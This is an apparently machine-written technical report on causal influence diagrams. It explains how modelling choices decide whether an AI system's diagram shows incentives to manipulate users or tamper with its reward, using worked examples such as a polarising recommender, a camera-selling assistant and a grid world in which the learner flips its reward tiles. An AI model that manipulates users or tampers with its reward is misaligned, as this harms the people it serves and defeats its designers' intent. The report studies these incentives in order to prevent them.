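# How modelling choices change what causal influence diagrams say about an AI system's incentives

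## What a causal influence diagram says about incentives

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem that shows what a decision-maker chooses, what objective it pursues, and how the world connects the two. Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s, mostly to help people decide better. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have used a causal version to work out which facts an AI system would gain from knowing and which parts of the world it would gain from influencing. They draw the system together with its surroundings and assume that it is good at pursuing its objective. Researchers have applied this method to reward tampering, where a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, and to whether a system will let people interrupt it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the definitions used below.

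An analyst can use a causal influence diagram to identify a system's incentives without knowing how the system works internally. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, assume only that the system is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. But the analyst has to draw the diagram correctly, and two competent analysts may draw the same system differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether it has an incentive to manipulate its users.

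### Nodes, arrows and paths

Take a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want the system to shift the user's opinions so that clicks come more easily. A diagram of this recommender, close to the one in *Agent Incentives*, has five nodes: the user's original opinion, a profile that estimates that opinion, the post, the user's later opinion, and the clicks. The arrows run as follows:

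- original opinion → profile → post
- original opinion → later opinion
- post → later opinion → clicks
- post → clicks

The post is a *decision node*, which has no rule for setting its value until the system adopts a policy (a rule for choosing a post given what it knows). The clicks are a *utility node*, a number whose expected value the system tries to maximise. If there are several utility nodes, it tries to maximise their expected sum. The other three are *chance nodes*, which some papers call structure nodes. Each takes its value from its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, by a fixed and possibly random rule.

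Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link* and shows what the system knows when it decides. The recommender sees the profile but not the original opinion, which has no arrow to the post. An arrow into a utility node marks a direct influence on value, and *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) points out that a variable without such an arrow may still matter through its effects. The original opinion, for example, has no arrow to the clicks but affects them through the later opinion and, by way of the profile, through the choice of post.

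A *directed path* is a route that follows the arrows forwards. Two such paths lead from the post to the clicks, one direct and one through the later opinion. Most disputes about manipulation are ultimately about whether the second path exists.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph, which gives only the structure, from the model, which adds every variable's possible values and the probabilities for every variable except the decision. Many models can fit the same graph. An arrow allows one variable to depend on another but doesn't require it, so a model in which posts never change anyone's opinion still fits the recommender's graph.

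A causal influence diagram (CID) must correctly predict the effects of intervening on any variable, whereas an ordinary influence diagram must do so only for decisions (Carey, 2024, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*). Suppose that every polarising post made the user's opinion extreme and every calm post left it moderate. A diagram without the arrow from later opinion to clicks could then match the data under every policy, because the post alone would predict the clicks perfectly. But if opinion drives the clicks, the diagram would miss the system's incentive to influence it. The appendix of *Agent Incentives* gives an abstract example of this kind. A good fit to observed behaviour therefore does not show that a diagram is correct.

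### The instrumental control incentive

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it would use its decision to influence X in order to increase its utility. This requires both that the system can influence X and that X affects its utility. An earlier definition, the intervention incentive of 2019, required only that control of X would be valuable. Carey and colleagues objected that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of bringing it about.

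Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives* places such an incentive on X, in a situation where the system knows pa^D, if every optimal policy π* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid pa^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid pa^D\,].$$

The right side is the expected total utility when the system follows its optimal policy. On the left side, X_d is the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d, and 𝒰 with the subscript X_d is the utility that results when X takes that value while the actual decision still affects everything else. The 2020 version of the definition makes explicit that, for every optimal policy, the two sides must differ for some situation with positive probability and some alternative decision d.

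In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate instrumental control incentives by imagining that the system has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it through every other route. If changing the first copy changes the utility, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X.

A *manipulation incentive* is an instrumental control incentive on a person's opinions, beliefs, preferences or choices that the designers did not want the system to influence. A *tampering incentive* is an instrumental control incentive on the process that produces the reward, such as the reward function or the feedback.

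### The recommender in numbers

Leave the profile aside for now, and let the system choose between a calm post and a polarising one.

- A calm post makes the user's opinion extreme with chance 0.1, a polarising post with chance 0.6.
- The chance of a click is 0.4, plus 0.4 if the opinion is extreme, plus 0.1 if the post is calm.

The utility is the click chance. A calm post has a utility of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54. A polarising post has a utility of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the optimal policy is to polarise.

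If the polarising post stays on the screen but the user has the opinion that a calm post would have left, the click chance falls from 0.64 to 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. Under the definition, this difference means there is an instrumental control incentive on the later opinion. Influence through opinion adds 0.20 to the click chance. The table shows all four combinations of post and opinion.

| Post on the screen | Opinion as after a calm post | Opinion as after a polarising post |
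|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Polarising | 0.44 | 0.64 |

In either column, the calm post scores 0.10 higher than the polarising one because people like it better for its own sake. The system chooses the polarising post only because it moves the user from the left column to the right one, which adds 0.20. Without this influence on the user's opinion, the system would post calm content.

The 0.20 can also be understood by giving each user a number from 1 to 10, with all numbers equally likely. Only users with number 1 turn extreme after a calm post, while users with numbers 1 to 6 do after a polarising post. The choice of post therefore changes users with numbers 2 to 6, who make up half of the total. Each of them becomes 0.4 more likely to click, so the average increase across all users is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

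That numbering is a small example of the *structural causal influence model* that the definition requires. In such a model, every variable except the decision is a deterministic function of its parents and its own random term, and all the random terms are independent. The definition needs this detail because the left side of the formula is a counterfactual. Nobody reads the polarising post while holding the opinion that the calm one would have produced. Carey notes that quantities mixing two incompatible interventions have drawn criticism because estimating them requires assumptions that no experiment can test. In the recommender, the assumption is that whatever makes a user easy to radicalise does not separately make that user click more. If it does, the 0.44 is wrong, and the trait belongs in the diagram as its own node.

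An incentive in this sense need not change what the system does. If the bonus for a calm post rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a calm post earns 0.74 and a polarising one 0.64, so the optimal policy is to post calm content every time. But a calm post would earn 0.94 if the user held the opinion that a polarising post produces. Because 0.94 differs from 0.74, the system still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion under the definition. Everitt and colleagues mention a related test, due to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, of whether the system would act differently if its decision did not influence the variable. With the original bonus it would, and with the larger one it would not. A manipulation incentive therefore means that the decision can affect utility through the user's opinion, but whether the system manipulates anyone also depends on how else the decision affects utility.

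### From formula to path

The graph alone is enough for a first answer. Under Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives*, a CID with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if there is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model compatible with the graph contains it. In the recommender, the later opinion and the clicks lie on such a path, but the original opinion and the profile do not. The system would benefit if it could set the user's original opinion, but no arrow leads from the post to that opinion, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on it.

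Changing the objective can remove the path through later opinion. For instance, designers could reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the original opinion.

### Value of information and response incentives

Two further concepts describe which variables a system would benefit from observing and which variables its decisions respond to. Both need a rule for when one variable carries information about another. Directed paths are not enough, because information can also travel against an arrow. For example, an extreme opinion is evidence that the user read a polarising post, although the opinion did not cause the post.

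The rule is *d-separation*. A set Z of variables with known values d-separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle node B is in Z. Z also blocks a path that contains a collider A → B ← C if neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z.

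All three patterns occur in the recommender. The original opinion, the profile and the post form a chain, so someone who knows the profile learns nothing more about the original opinion from seeing which post the system chose based on it. The original opinion influences both the profile and the later opinion, forming a fork, so the profile helps to predict the later opinion. The later opinion is a collider because both the post and the original opinion influence it. If a coin toss picked the posts, the post alone would carry no information about the original opinion, but an observer who saw that a user held an extreme opinion after a calm post would have some reason to think the user already leaned that way.

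The d-separation rule is useful because of a theorem by Judea Pearl. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it as follows: if Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the graph. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that if Z leaves a path open, the variables are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

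A variable has *value of information* if observing it before deciding raises the best expected utility the system can attain. The concept applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision. Theorem 9 of *Agent Incentives* shows that a single-decision CID admits value of information for X if and only if the decision and the other observations do not d-separate X from the utility nodes downstream of the decision.

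Suppose that half the users hold their opinions loosely and half hold them firmly. A polarising post always makes a loose holder extreme and makes a firm holder extreme with probability 0.2, so the average stays at 0.6. A calm post makes either kind extreme with probability 0.1, as before. A system that cannot tell the two kinds apart shows everyone polarising posts and earns 0.64. If the profile reveals which kind a user is, the system shows polarising posts to loose holders, earning 0.80, and calm posts to firm holders, earning 0.54 rather than the 0.48 that polarising posts would bring. Its average is then 0.67, so the profile is worth 0.03. A second file computed only from the profile would be worth zero whatever the numbers, because the profile blocks every path between that file and the clicks. The link from such a file to the post is *nonrequisite*, meaning that an optimal policy can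 ignore it.

A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. A graph admits a response incentive if and only if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after all nonrequisite information links are removed (Theorem 12). The original opinion meets this condition because such a path runs through the profile. The incentive is also present in the numerical case, where making a firmly held opinion loosely held changes the post from calm to polarising.

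There can be a response incentive on a variable that has no value of information. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In this hypothetical, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Once the predictor knows the school, race does not help it predict the grade, so race has no value of information. There can still be a response incentive on race, because a change of race would change the school and with it the prediction. Gender affects nothing relevant in the example, so its link to the prediction is nonrequisite and there can be no response incentive on it. A response incentive can be harmful, as it is here, or it can be what designers want, as when a system responds to its shutdown button.

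### "Admits" and "has"

All three criteria are if-and-only-if statements about what a graph admits, and they are easy to overinterpret. The proof of Theorem 18 shows why a missing path rules out the incentive, whereas a present path shows only that the incentive is possible.

Suppose no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Then either no path runs from the decision to X, or none runs from X to a utility node. In the first case, X takes the same value whatever the system decides, so X_d equals X. In the second, setting X to any value does not change the utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal. The argument does not depend on specific numbers or on how well the system optimises, so it holds for every model that fits the graph.

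To prove the other direction, it is enough to give one model in which the incentive exists. In this model, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are zero. In the recommender, the post is 0 or 1, the later opinion equals the post, and the clicks equal the opinion. The best policy is to post 1, which makes the clicks 1. If the opinion were instead the one that a post of 0 would have produced, the clicks would drop to 0, so the incentive exists. No real user behaves like this, but the proof doesn't require a realistic model.

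A graph that admits an incentive may therefore describe a system that has none. If extreme opinions have no effect on clicks in the recommender example, the calm post earns 0.5 and the polarising post 0.4, whatever the user thinks. The incentive disappears even though the graph still contains the path through opinion.

Authors sometimes blur the distinction between admitting an incentive and having one. *MONA* (2025) uses Theorem 18 to compare ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward over many steps, with a method that trains each action on its immediate reward and an approval score. Its theorem states that an agent trained the second way "has" a control incentive on the current state and its rewards but none on later states, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. "Has" is stronger than the criterion supports, and the paper's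 own proof uses "admits". The safety claim still holds, because the absence of an incentive on later states follows from the missing paths, whatever the numbers are.

The graph also does not show the size of an incentive. If an extreme opinion added 0.001 to the click chance instead of 0.4, influence through opinion would be worth 0.0005 instead of 0.20, and the calm post would easily be the better choice. The diagram and the conclusion drawn from it would stay the same. Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* lists among its limitations that its results do not help to compare the strength of incentives.

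Even when a diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on a variable, the system may still change that variable as a side effect. Suppose opinion has no effect on clicks and the 0.1 bonus goes to polarising posts instead. The system shows polarising posts and six in ten users become extreme, but it has no incentive to control their opinions because those opinions don't affect its reward. Carey and colleagues also warn that if another variable moves together with opinion, an incentive to control that variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control opinion.

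The method's reliable conclusions are thus those drawn from a missing path, and they depend on the diagram being accurate. Before applying any theorem, the analyst chooses which variables to include, how finely to divide them, how many time steps to show and which arrows to leave out. The analyst also decides which parts of the system adapt to the consequences of what they do, and whether to model the user as a fixed process or as someone with a strategy. Any of these choices can add or remove a path, and when several diagrams are plausible, which of two safety proposals looks better may depend on which one the analyst uses.

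## Choosing the variables: splitting, merging and leaving out

The choice of variables determines whether an analyst can use the diagram to study reward tampering. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each time step the world is in some state, and the system picks an action and receives a reward that depends on the state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that stay the same over time. The usual diagram of an MDP represents the whole state at each time step with a single chance node, and the system influences its reward along the path action → next state → reward.

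The analyst decides what the state node includes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the state could be the positions of dirt and obstacles for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the entire universe for a system that acts in the wider world. Neither diagram shows tampering separately from the task. The vacuum cleaner's state omits the computer that calculates the reward, so the diagram contains nothing to tamper with. The universe-sized state includes that computer, so the same path represents both doing the task and rewriting the reward program.

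### The reward function as a separate node

The running example in the reward tampering paper is a grid world in which the system pushes rocks and diamonds. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. One tile sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. Each value is either +1 or −1, and stepping on a tile flips its value. The values start out wrong, so rocks earn reward instead of diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects them. An ordinary reinforcement learner with an optimal policy sets both tiles to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3 at each step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

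Now suppose one node represents the whole grid, including the tiles. The optimal policy stays the same because the environment has not changed, but the diagram no longer marks two of the tiles as the reward function. This is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write that tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". Their definition of tampering depends on treating part of the environment as the reward function. It also depends on conditions the designers take for granted, here that the system neither avoids the user nor steps on the reward tiles.

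If the reward function's parameters get their own node at each time step, the single path becomes two:

- action → next state → reward
- action → next reward parameters → reward

The designers want the system to earn reward by the path through the state. The path through the parameters makes a tampering incentive possible but not certain. For example, the system would gain nothing by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state.

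*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats these two diagrams as a coarse-grained and a fine-grained picture of the same MDP. To be accurate, a diagram should have a directed path from X to Y exactly when an outside change to X could affect Y, and it must not imply independences that do not hold. Within those limits, the analyst chooses whether to split or combine variables and which ones to show. The paper describes the choice of *granularity*, how finely the diagram divides the system, as a trade-off between detail and the big picture.

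For incentive analysis, a node needs splitting if it mixes things the designers want the system to influence with things they do not. Separating the reward parameters from the state may not be enough. In the grid world, the system can change the parameters by walking up to the user, who then corrects them, or by flipping tiles itself. The designers want only the first, but the diagram covers both with one arrow from action to parameters, so the user's correction should have its own node. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe a kind of tampering that leaves the reward function intact but corrupts the information that function receives about the world. An analyst can only represent this by separating the information from the state it describes.

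### Three rules for control incentives

Marginalising out a chance node means deleting it and drawing an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children. Merging several nodes means replacing them with one node that takes over all their arrows to and from the rest of the graph. Three rules about these operations follow from the path criterion in *Agent Incentives*. The derivation is original to this report and covers diagrams with a single decision in which the analyst removes or merges only chance nodes.

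Marginalising out a node doesn't change whether the diagram allows a control incentive on any remaining node. The diagram allows one on X exactly when there is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In a graph without cycles, this means that the decision is an ancestor of X and X is an ancestor of a utility node. Marginalising preserves these relations because a route A → Z → B becomes A → B, and every new arrow stands for a route that already existed. If an analyst removes the later opinion from the recommender diagram, for instance, the original opinion gains an arrow to the clicks, but there is still no path from the post to the original opinion, so the diagram still rules out a control incentive on the original opinion.

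Verdicts in causal modelling do not always have this stability. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) describe a case where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. In a model with only the two throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes. Once the modeller adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest trusting a verdict if it stops changing as the modeller adds variables. Adding variables does not change control verdicts on the nodes already drawn, provided that correctly marginalising the larger diagram gives the smaller one.

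Removing a variable distorts value of information more easily. If an analyst removes the recommender's profile, an arrow runs from the original opinion straight to the post, as though the system could see the opinion itself. In the earlier example with loosely and firmly held opinions, knowing which kind a user held was worth 0.03. Suppose that the profile is right only four times in five. Even for users it labels firm, a polarising post then yields 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.544, slightly more than the 0.54 from a calm one. The system therefore polarises everybody, and the profile is worth nothing. An analyst who had removed the profile would still calculate a value of 0.03.

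If the detailed graph admits an incentive on one of the nodes being merged, the merged graph also admits it on the merged node, because any directed path from the decision through the original node to a utility node also runs through the merged one. But merging can also make the graph admit an incentive that the detailed graph doesn't, because a path may enter the merged node through one part and leave it through another. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) also warns that arbitrary merging can introduce directed connections that the original graph lacked.

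Merging variables can create a false alarm. Suppose the recommender's posts change a user's mood, which has no effect on clicks, while the user's interests affect clicks but are not affected by posts. Neither variable lies on a path from the post to the clicks. If an analyst merges both into a node called "user state", the graph contains post → user state → clicks and admits an incentive to control the user.

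A numerical example shows where the error comes from. Half the users have broad interests. A user clicks with probability 0.3, plus 0.4 if they have broad interests and 0.1 if the post is funny. A funny post leaves the user cheerful with probability 0.9, and a plain post with probability 0.5. The average click rate is 0.6 for funny posts and 0.5 for plain ones, so the system posts funny content. If users still saw the funny post but had the state that a plain post would have produced, some would be glum instead of cheerful, but their interests would be the same and the click rate would still be 0.6. By the definition, there is therefore no incentive on the user state.

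The merged node can carry these numbers correctly because it still records mood and interests separately. *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (2026) describes merging as replacing several variables with one whose components are the originals. The false alarm arises only when someone reads the graph without the numbers. So if no path runs through a merged node, all its parts can be ruled out. A path through the node is a reason to split it and check the graph again.

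Merging nodes creates a cycle if a directed path leaves the merged group and later returns to it, and the result is then no longer a causal influence diagram. In the recommender, using a single node for the user's opinion would create the loop opinion → profile → post → opinion, so the analyst needs separate nodes for the opinion before the post and the opinion after it. Both of the 2026 papers on merging cover only merges that leave the graph acyclic.

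### Common causes and shared effects

In *reward modelling*, a system learns its reward function from human feedback while it acts. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw a node for the person's preferences, which the system cannot observe, and a node for each round of feedback. The feedback depends on the preferences and on what the system has done so far. Each reward depends on the current state and all earlier feedback. They marginalise out the learned reward model, so it has no node and arrows run directly from the feedback to the rewards. They could not marginalise out the preferences, because these are a common cause of all the feedback.

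Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer short or long answers, and each vote matches the preference nine times in ten. After one vote for short answers, the chance that the next vote also favours short ones is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the analyst deletes the preferences, the votes have no common source, and the diagram implies that the chance stays at 0.5. An arrow from the first vote to the second would restore the correlation, but it would falsely imply that a clerk who altered the first vote on the record could change how the person votes next.

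In general, an analyst can marginalise out a chance node if it has only one child or if its parents fully determine its value. This condition follows from the requirement that the model's random terms be independent. If a node has several children and some randomness of its own, removing it leaves those children correlated in a way that the remaining arrows cannot represent. The analyst can remove the reward model if training on the same feedback always gives the same model.

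Leaving out the preferences would not change any conclusion about what the system has an incentive to control, because the system's actions do not affect them. It would distort conclusions about information, most seriously in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, where the reward depends directly on the person's preferences and the system has to infer them by watching what the person does. Without a node for preferences, the diagram would show no reason to watch the person to learn what they want.

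Merging all the votes into one "feedback" node would also remove the common cause, since the correlation would then be internal to that node. *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* handles an unobserved cause this way when both of its children belong to the merged group. In reward modelling, though, the system may see the first vote before it acts again, and that action may influence the second vote, in which case merging the votes would create a cycle.

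Effects that variables share matter for utility. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* calls a graph *value sufficient* if it includes every effect shared by any two of its variables. Its example is a person who judges the value of orange juice separately from the value of a medicine, until it turns out that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Marginalising out the side effect would replace it with arrows from the juice and the medicine to the utility, which is harmless for control verdicts. Omitting it without adding those arrows removes paths, so an analyst may wrongly rule out an incentive.

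### Separating belief from preference

Splitting a person's "state of mind" variable into beliefs and preferences can help distinguish informing someone from manipulating them. Suppose an online shop's assistant earns reward for each camera it sells. Its designers want customers to learn what the camera can do, but they don't want the assistant to make customers crave it. The assistant can send a plain description or an emotive advert.

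- A sale has a base chance of 0.10.
- It is 0.40 more likely if the customer believes the camera meets their needs. This happens with chance 0.90 after the description and 0.45 after the advert.
- It is 0.30 more likely if the customer craves the newest model. This happens with chance 0.20 after the description and 0.80 after the advert.
- It is 0.05 more likely with the advert in any case, because the advert has a one-click order button.

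The description earns 0.10 + 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.52. The advert earns 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.57, so the assistant sends the advert. In the table, the advert stays on the screen, but parts of the customer's state of mind are set to what they would have been if the assistant had sent the description.

| What the description would have left | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 |
| The preference only | 0.39 |
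| The belief only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.57 |

The advert gains 0.18 by changing what customers want and loses 0.18 by informing them badly, so under the definition there is an instrumental control incentive on the preference and another on the belief. If the analyst had combined preference and belief into one state-of-mind node, the two effects would cancel and the model would contain no incentive on that node. The merging rule therefore holds for verdicts based on the graph, which still has a path through the state of mind, but can fail for verdicts calculated from particular numbers.

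If the designers restrict the assistant to descriptions from a checked list, and these never affect what a customer wants, the split diagram loses its arrow from message to preference. This rules out an incentive to manipulate preferences but leaves the influence on beliefs that the designers want. The merged diagram has the same path from message through state of mind to sale with or without the restriction, so an analyst could not see from it that the restriction achieved anything.

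Even after the split, an incentive on belief covers false beliefs as well as true ones, because the sale depends on what customers think the camera can do. Separating informing from misleading would also require a node for what the camera really does, and the designers would need to state that only accurate beliefs are acceptable. Leaving out the arrow to preferences is also an empirical assumption, and it may be wrong. Someone who learns where the battery's metals come from may stop wanting the camera.

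### Tests for a good variable

Halpern and Hitchcock hold that there is no uniquely correct set of variables, but that once a modeller has picked a set, the world determines which equations hold among them. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) agrees that building a good model is still more an art than a science, but it recommends including variables that describe how a cause works, especially if it can work in more than one way. In the recommender example, the user's later opinion is such a variable. Without it, the diagram would not distinguish a post that people like from one that changes their opinions.

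*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also advises that a variable should stand for something that matters in itself or that a system could use as a means. It should be clear how to measure the variable and how to intervene on it, since otherwise its causal relations are not well defined. For example, a questionnaire may measure a customer's craving for a new camera, but an intervention on the craving is harder to specify, because most things that would create a craving also change beliefs. Until an analyst can describe an intervention on the craving alone, its arrows in the diagram have no clear meaning.

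A modeller who merges variables needs to define what it means to observe the merged variable and to intervene on it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a gambler who plays two rounds on a slot machine and learns from the first. They merge the odds in the two rounds into a single variable. Observing it means observing the odds in the second round, while intervening on it means setting the odds in both rounds.

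Variables must also be logically independent. Halpern and Hitchcock take an example from David Lewis in which one variable records whether Martha says hello and another whether she says hello loudly. Setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" makes no sense. James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, calls a closely related requirement *independent fixability*. The definition of an instrumental control incentive combines the outcomes of two different decisions, so it relies on this requirement. If a diagram has separate nodes for "the user read the post" and "the user read the post twice", some of those combinations are impossible and the incentive is undefined. A single variable for the number of readings avoids the problem.

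The same difficulty can arise between utility nodes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of two agents, one who wants more bicycles in the world and one who wants fewer. Their utilities are related logically, not causally, so no one could intervene on one without affecting the other. The paper defines utilities as functions of the variables instead of giving them nodes.

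Finally, a variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and there should be enough of them to distinguish the cases that matter to the analysis. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner with a stuck door that opens only after a hard push. Two values, hard push or not, are enough to predict whether it opens. If any push also sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value to separate a gentle push from no push. Similarly, classifying a user's political views as "moderate" or "extreme" may be enough to predict their clicks, but an analyst worried that a recommender favours one political side has to record which extreme the user moved towards.

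### When a coarse diagram is faithful

Merging variables into one that records each of their values keeps all the information in them. Analysts often summarise several variables in one number instead, which can make interventions ambiguous. The standard example in the philosophy of causation, from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, is total cholesterol, which adds together a kind of cholesterol that raises the risk of heart disease and a kind long thought to lower it. Two drugs could raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart.

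*Causal abstraction* theory describes when a coarse model faithfully represents a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states a condition for this, and the condition fails if two detailed values share a coarse value but have different effects downstream. For example, the mood and interests variables from earlier could be merged into an engagement score that gives each user one point for a cheerful mood and one for broad interests. A score of 1 would then cover both cheerful users with narrow interests and glum users with broad ones, and these two groups click at very different rates. An analyst who knows only the scores would see the following figures.

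| Engagement score | Share of users after a plain post | Share after a funny post | Click rate if the post is funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

With the scores that a funny post produces, the average click rate is 0.60. With the scores that a plain post would have produced, it is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.52. The analyst would conclude that influence through the score is worth 0.08 to the system and that the system has an incentive to control the score. In the detailed model, changing users' moods has no effect on clicks, so the correct figure is zero. This false alarm is worse than the one from merging because it appears in the numbers as well as in the graph.

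*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) measures such failures by working out an answer in the detailed model and summarising it, then comparing the result with the answer obtained by summarising first and working in the coarse model. The *abstraction error* is the largest gap between the two answers over all the questions the coarse model should handle. For the question above about the engagement score, the gap is 0.08.

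A coarse model can be faithful for some interventions and not for others, so whether it is adequate depends on the question. An analyst who only wants to know how many clicks each kind of post brings can safely use the score, since its averages of 0.50 and 0.60 are right. The coarse model fails when the analyst needs to know what would happen if the user's score came from a different post, which every test for an instrumental control incentive requires.

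A modeller can treat what a summary leaves out as an unknown instead of averaging over it. One construction in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) groups the states of an MDP into blocks and turns the process into a two-player game. One player chooses which detailed state in the block is the real one, and the other then chooses the action. When the engagement score is 1, this would replace the misleading click rate of 0.44 with a range from 0.40 to 0.80. The range is less convenient, but an analyst could see from it that the score does not determine the click rate.

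Other diagrams can be split into parts that are solved one at a time. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) considers a consumer who spends some money now and saves the rest for a second period. The savings are a *bridge variable*, since the first decision affects the second period only through them. A modeller can solve the second period first, record the best value attainable from each amount of savings, and use that record in place of the second period when solving the first. The modeller can then still assess incentives involving the savings and whatever comes before them, but not anything later.

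Choosing variables is harder when a model includes decision-makers, because their decision rules can change when the world around them does. Jørgensen and colleagues note that earlier work on causal abstraction dealt with models without agents, and they extend it to *causal games*, which are causal models with several decision-makers. They ask when a coarse model with one agent is faithful to a detailed model with several. For example, it may be faithful to model a learning system made up of an actor and a critic as one agent. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. Kenton and colleagues point out that leaving variables out can also change which of the remaining ones look like decisions, so an analyst deciding how detailed to make a diagram also needs to consider where its agents are.

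## Deciding which parts of the system adapt to their consequences

An analyst who draws a causal influence diagram has to mark some nodes as decisions and some as utilities. The labels are obvious for a chess program but harder to assign in a learning system where one part chooses actions, another estimates how good those actions are, and a third is a model that engineers fitted once and have not updated since. Kenton and colleagues propose testing a variable by changing its consequences, letting the system learn about the change, and checking whether the rule that sets the variable also changes. If it does, the variable is a decision and the system contains an agent.

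The test separates systems that produce an outcome for a reason from those that produce it by accident. A firm will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Orseau and colleagues had earlier defined an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described compactly by an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

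In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left finds it with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the move chooses left. The mouse would also switch if the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the opposite way.

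The mouse can adapt to the change only if it can learn of it. Suppose it runs the course many times and adapts only between runs. If the experimenter moves the cheese for every run, the mouse can learn from the change. If the experimenter moves it once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, the mouse walks to the wrong square. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use *pre-policy intervention* for a change that the system can adapt to and *post-policy intervention* for one that comes too late. An experimenter who made only post-policy interventions would see no difference between the mouse and the rock.

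### Mechanism nodes

An ordinary causal influence diagram cannot show a rule changing, because its nodes stand for values. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a second node for every variable to represent its *mechanism*, the rule for how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule. In the mouse's graph, the other two mechanisms are how slippery the ice is and which side the cheese tends to be on.

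Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable and to any other mechanism that responds to it. Here, the ice and the cheese both have an arrow to the mouse's decision rule. These arrows run from the consequences to the decision, opposite to the arrows in the ordinary diagram.

Much work on causality assumes that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For instance, altitude affects temperature by the same physical law in every country, however high the country is. Decision rules break this assumption because an agent can change its rule in response to other mechanisms. When two agents respond to each other's rules, the arrows between mechanisms form a cycle, which may have several stable outcomes or none. Kenton and colleagues assume there is exactly one stable outcome, while Jørgensen and colleagues associate the model with a set of probability distributions, one for each stable outcome.

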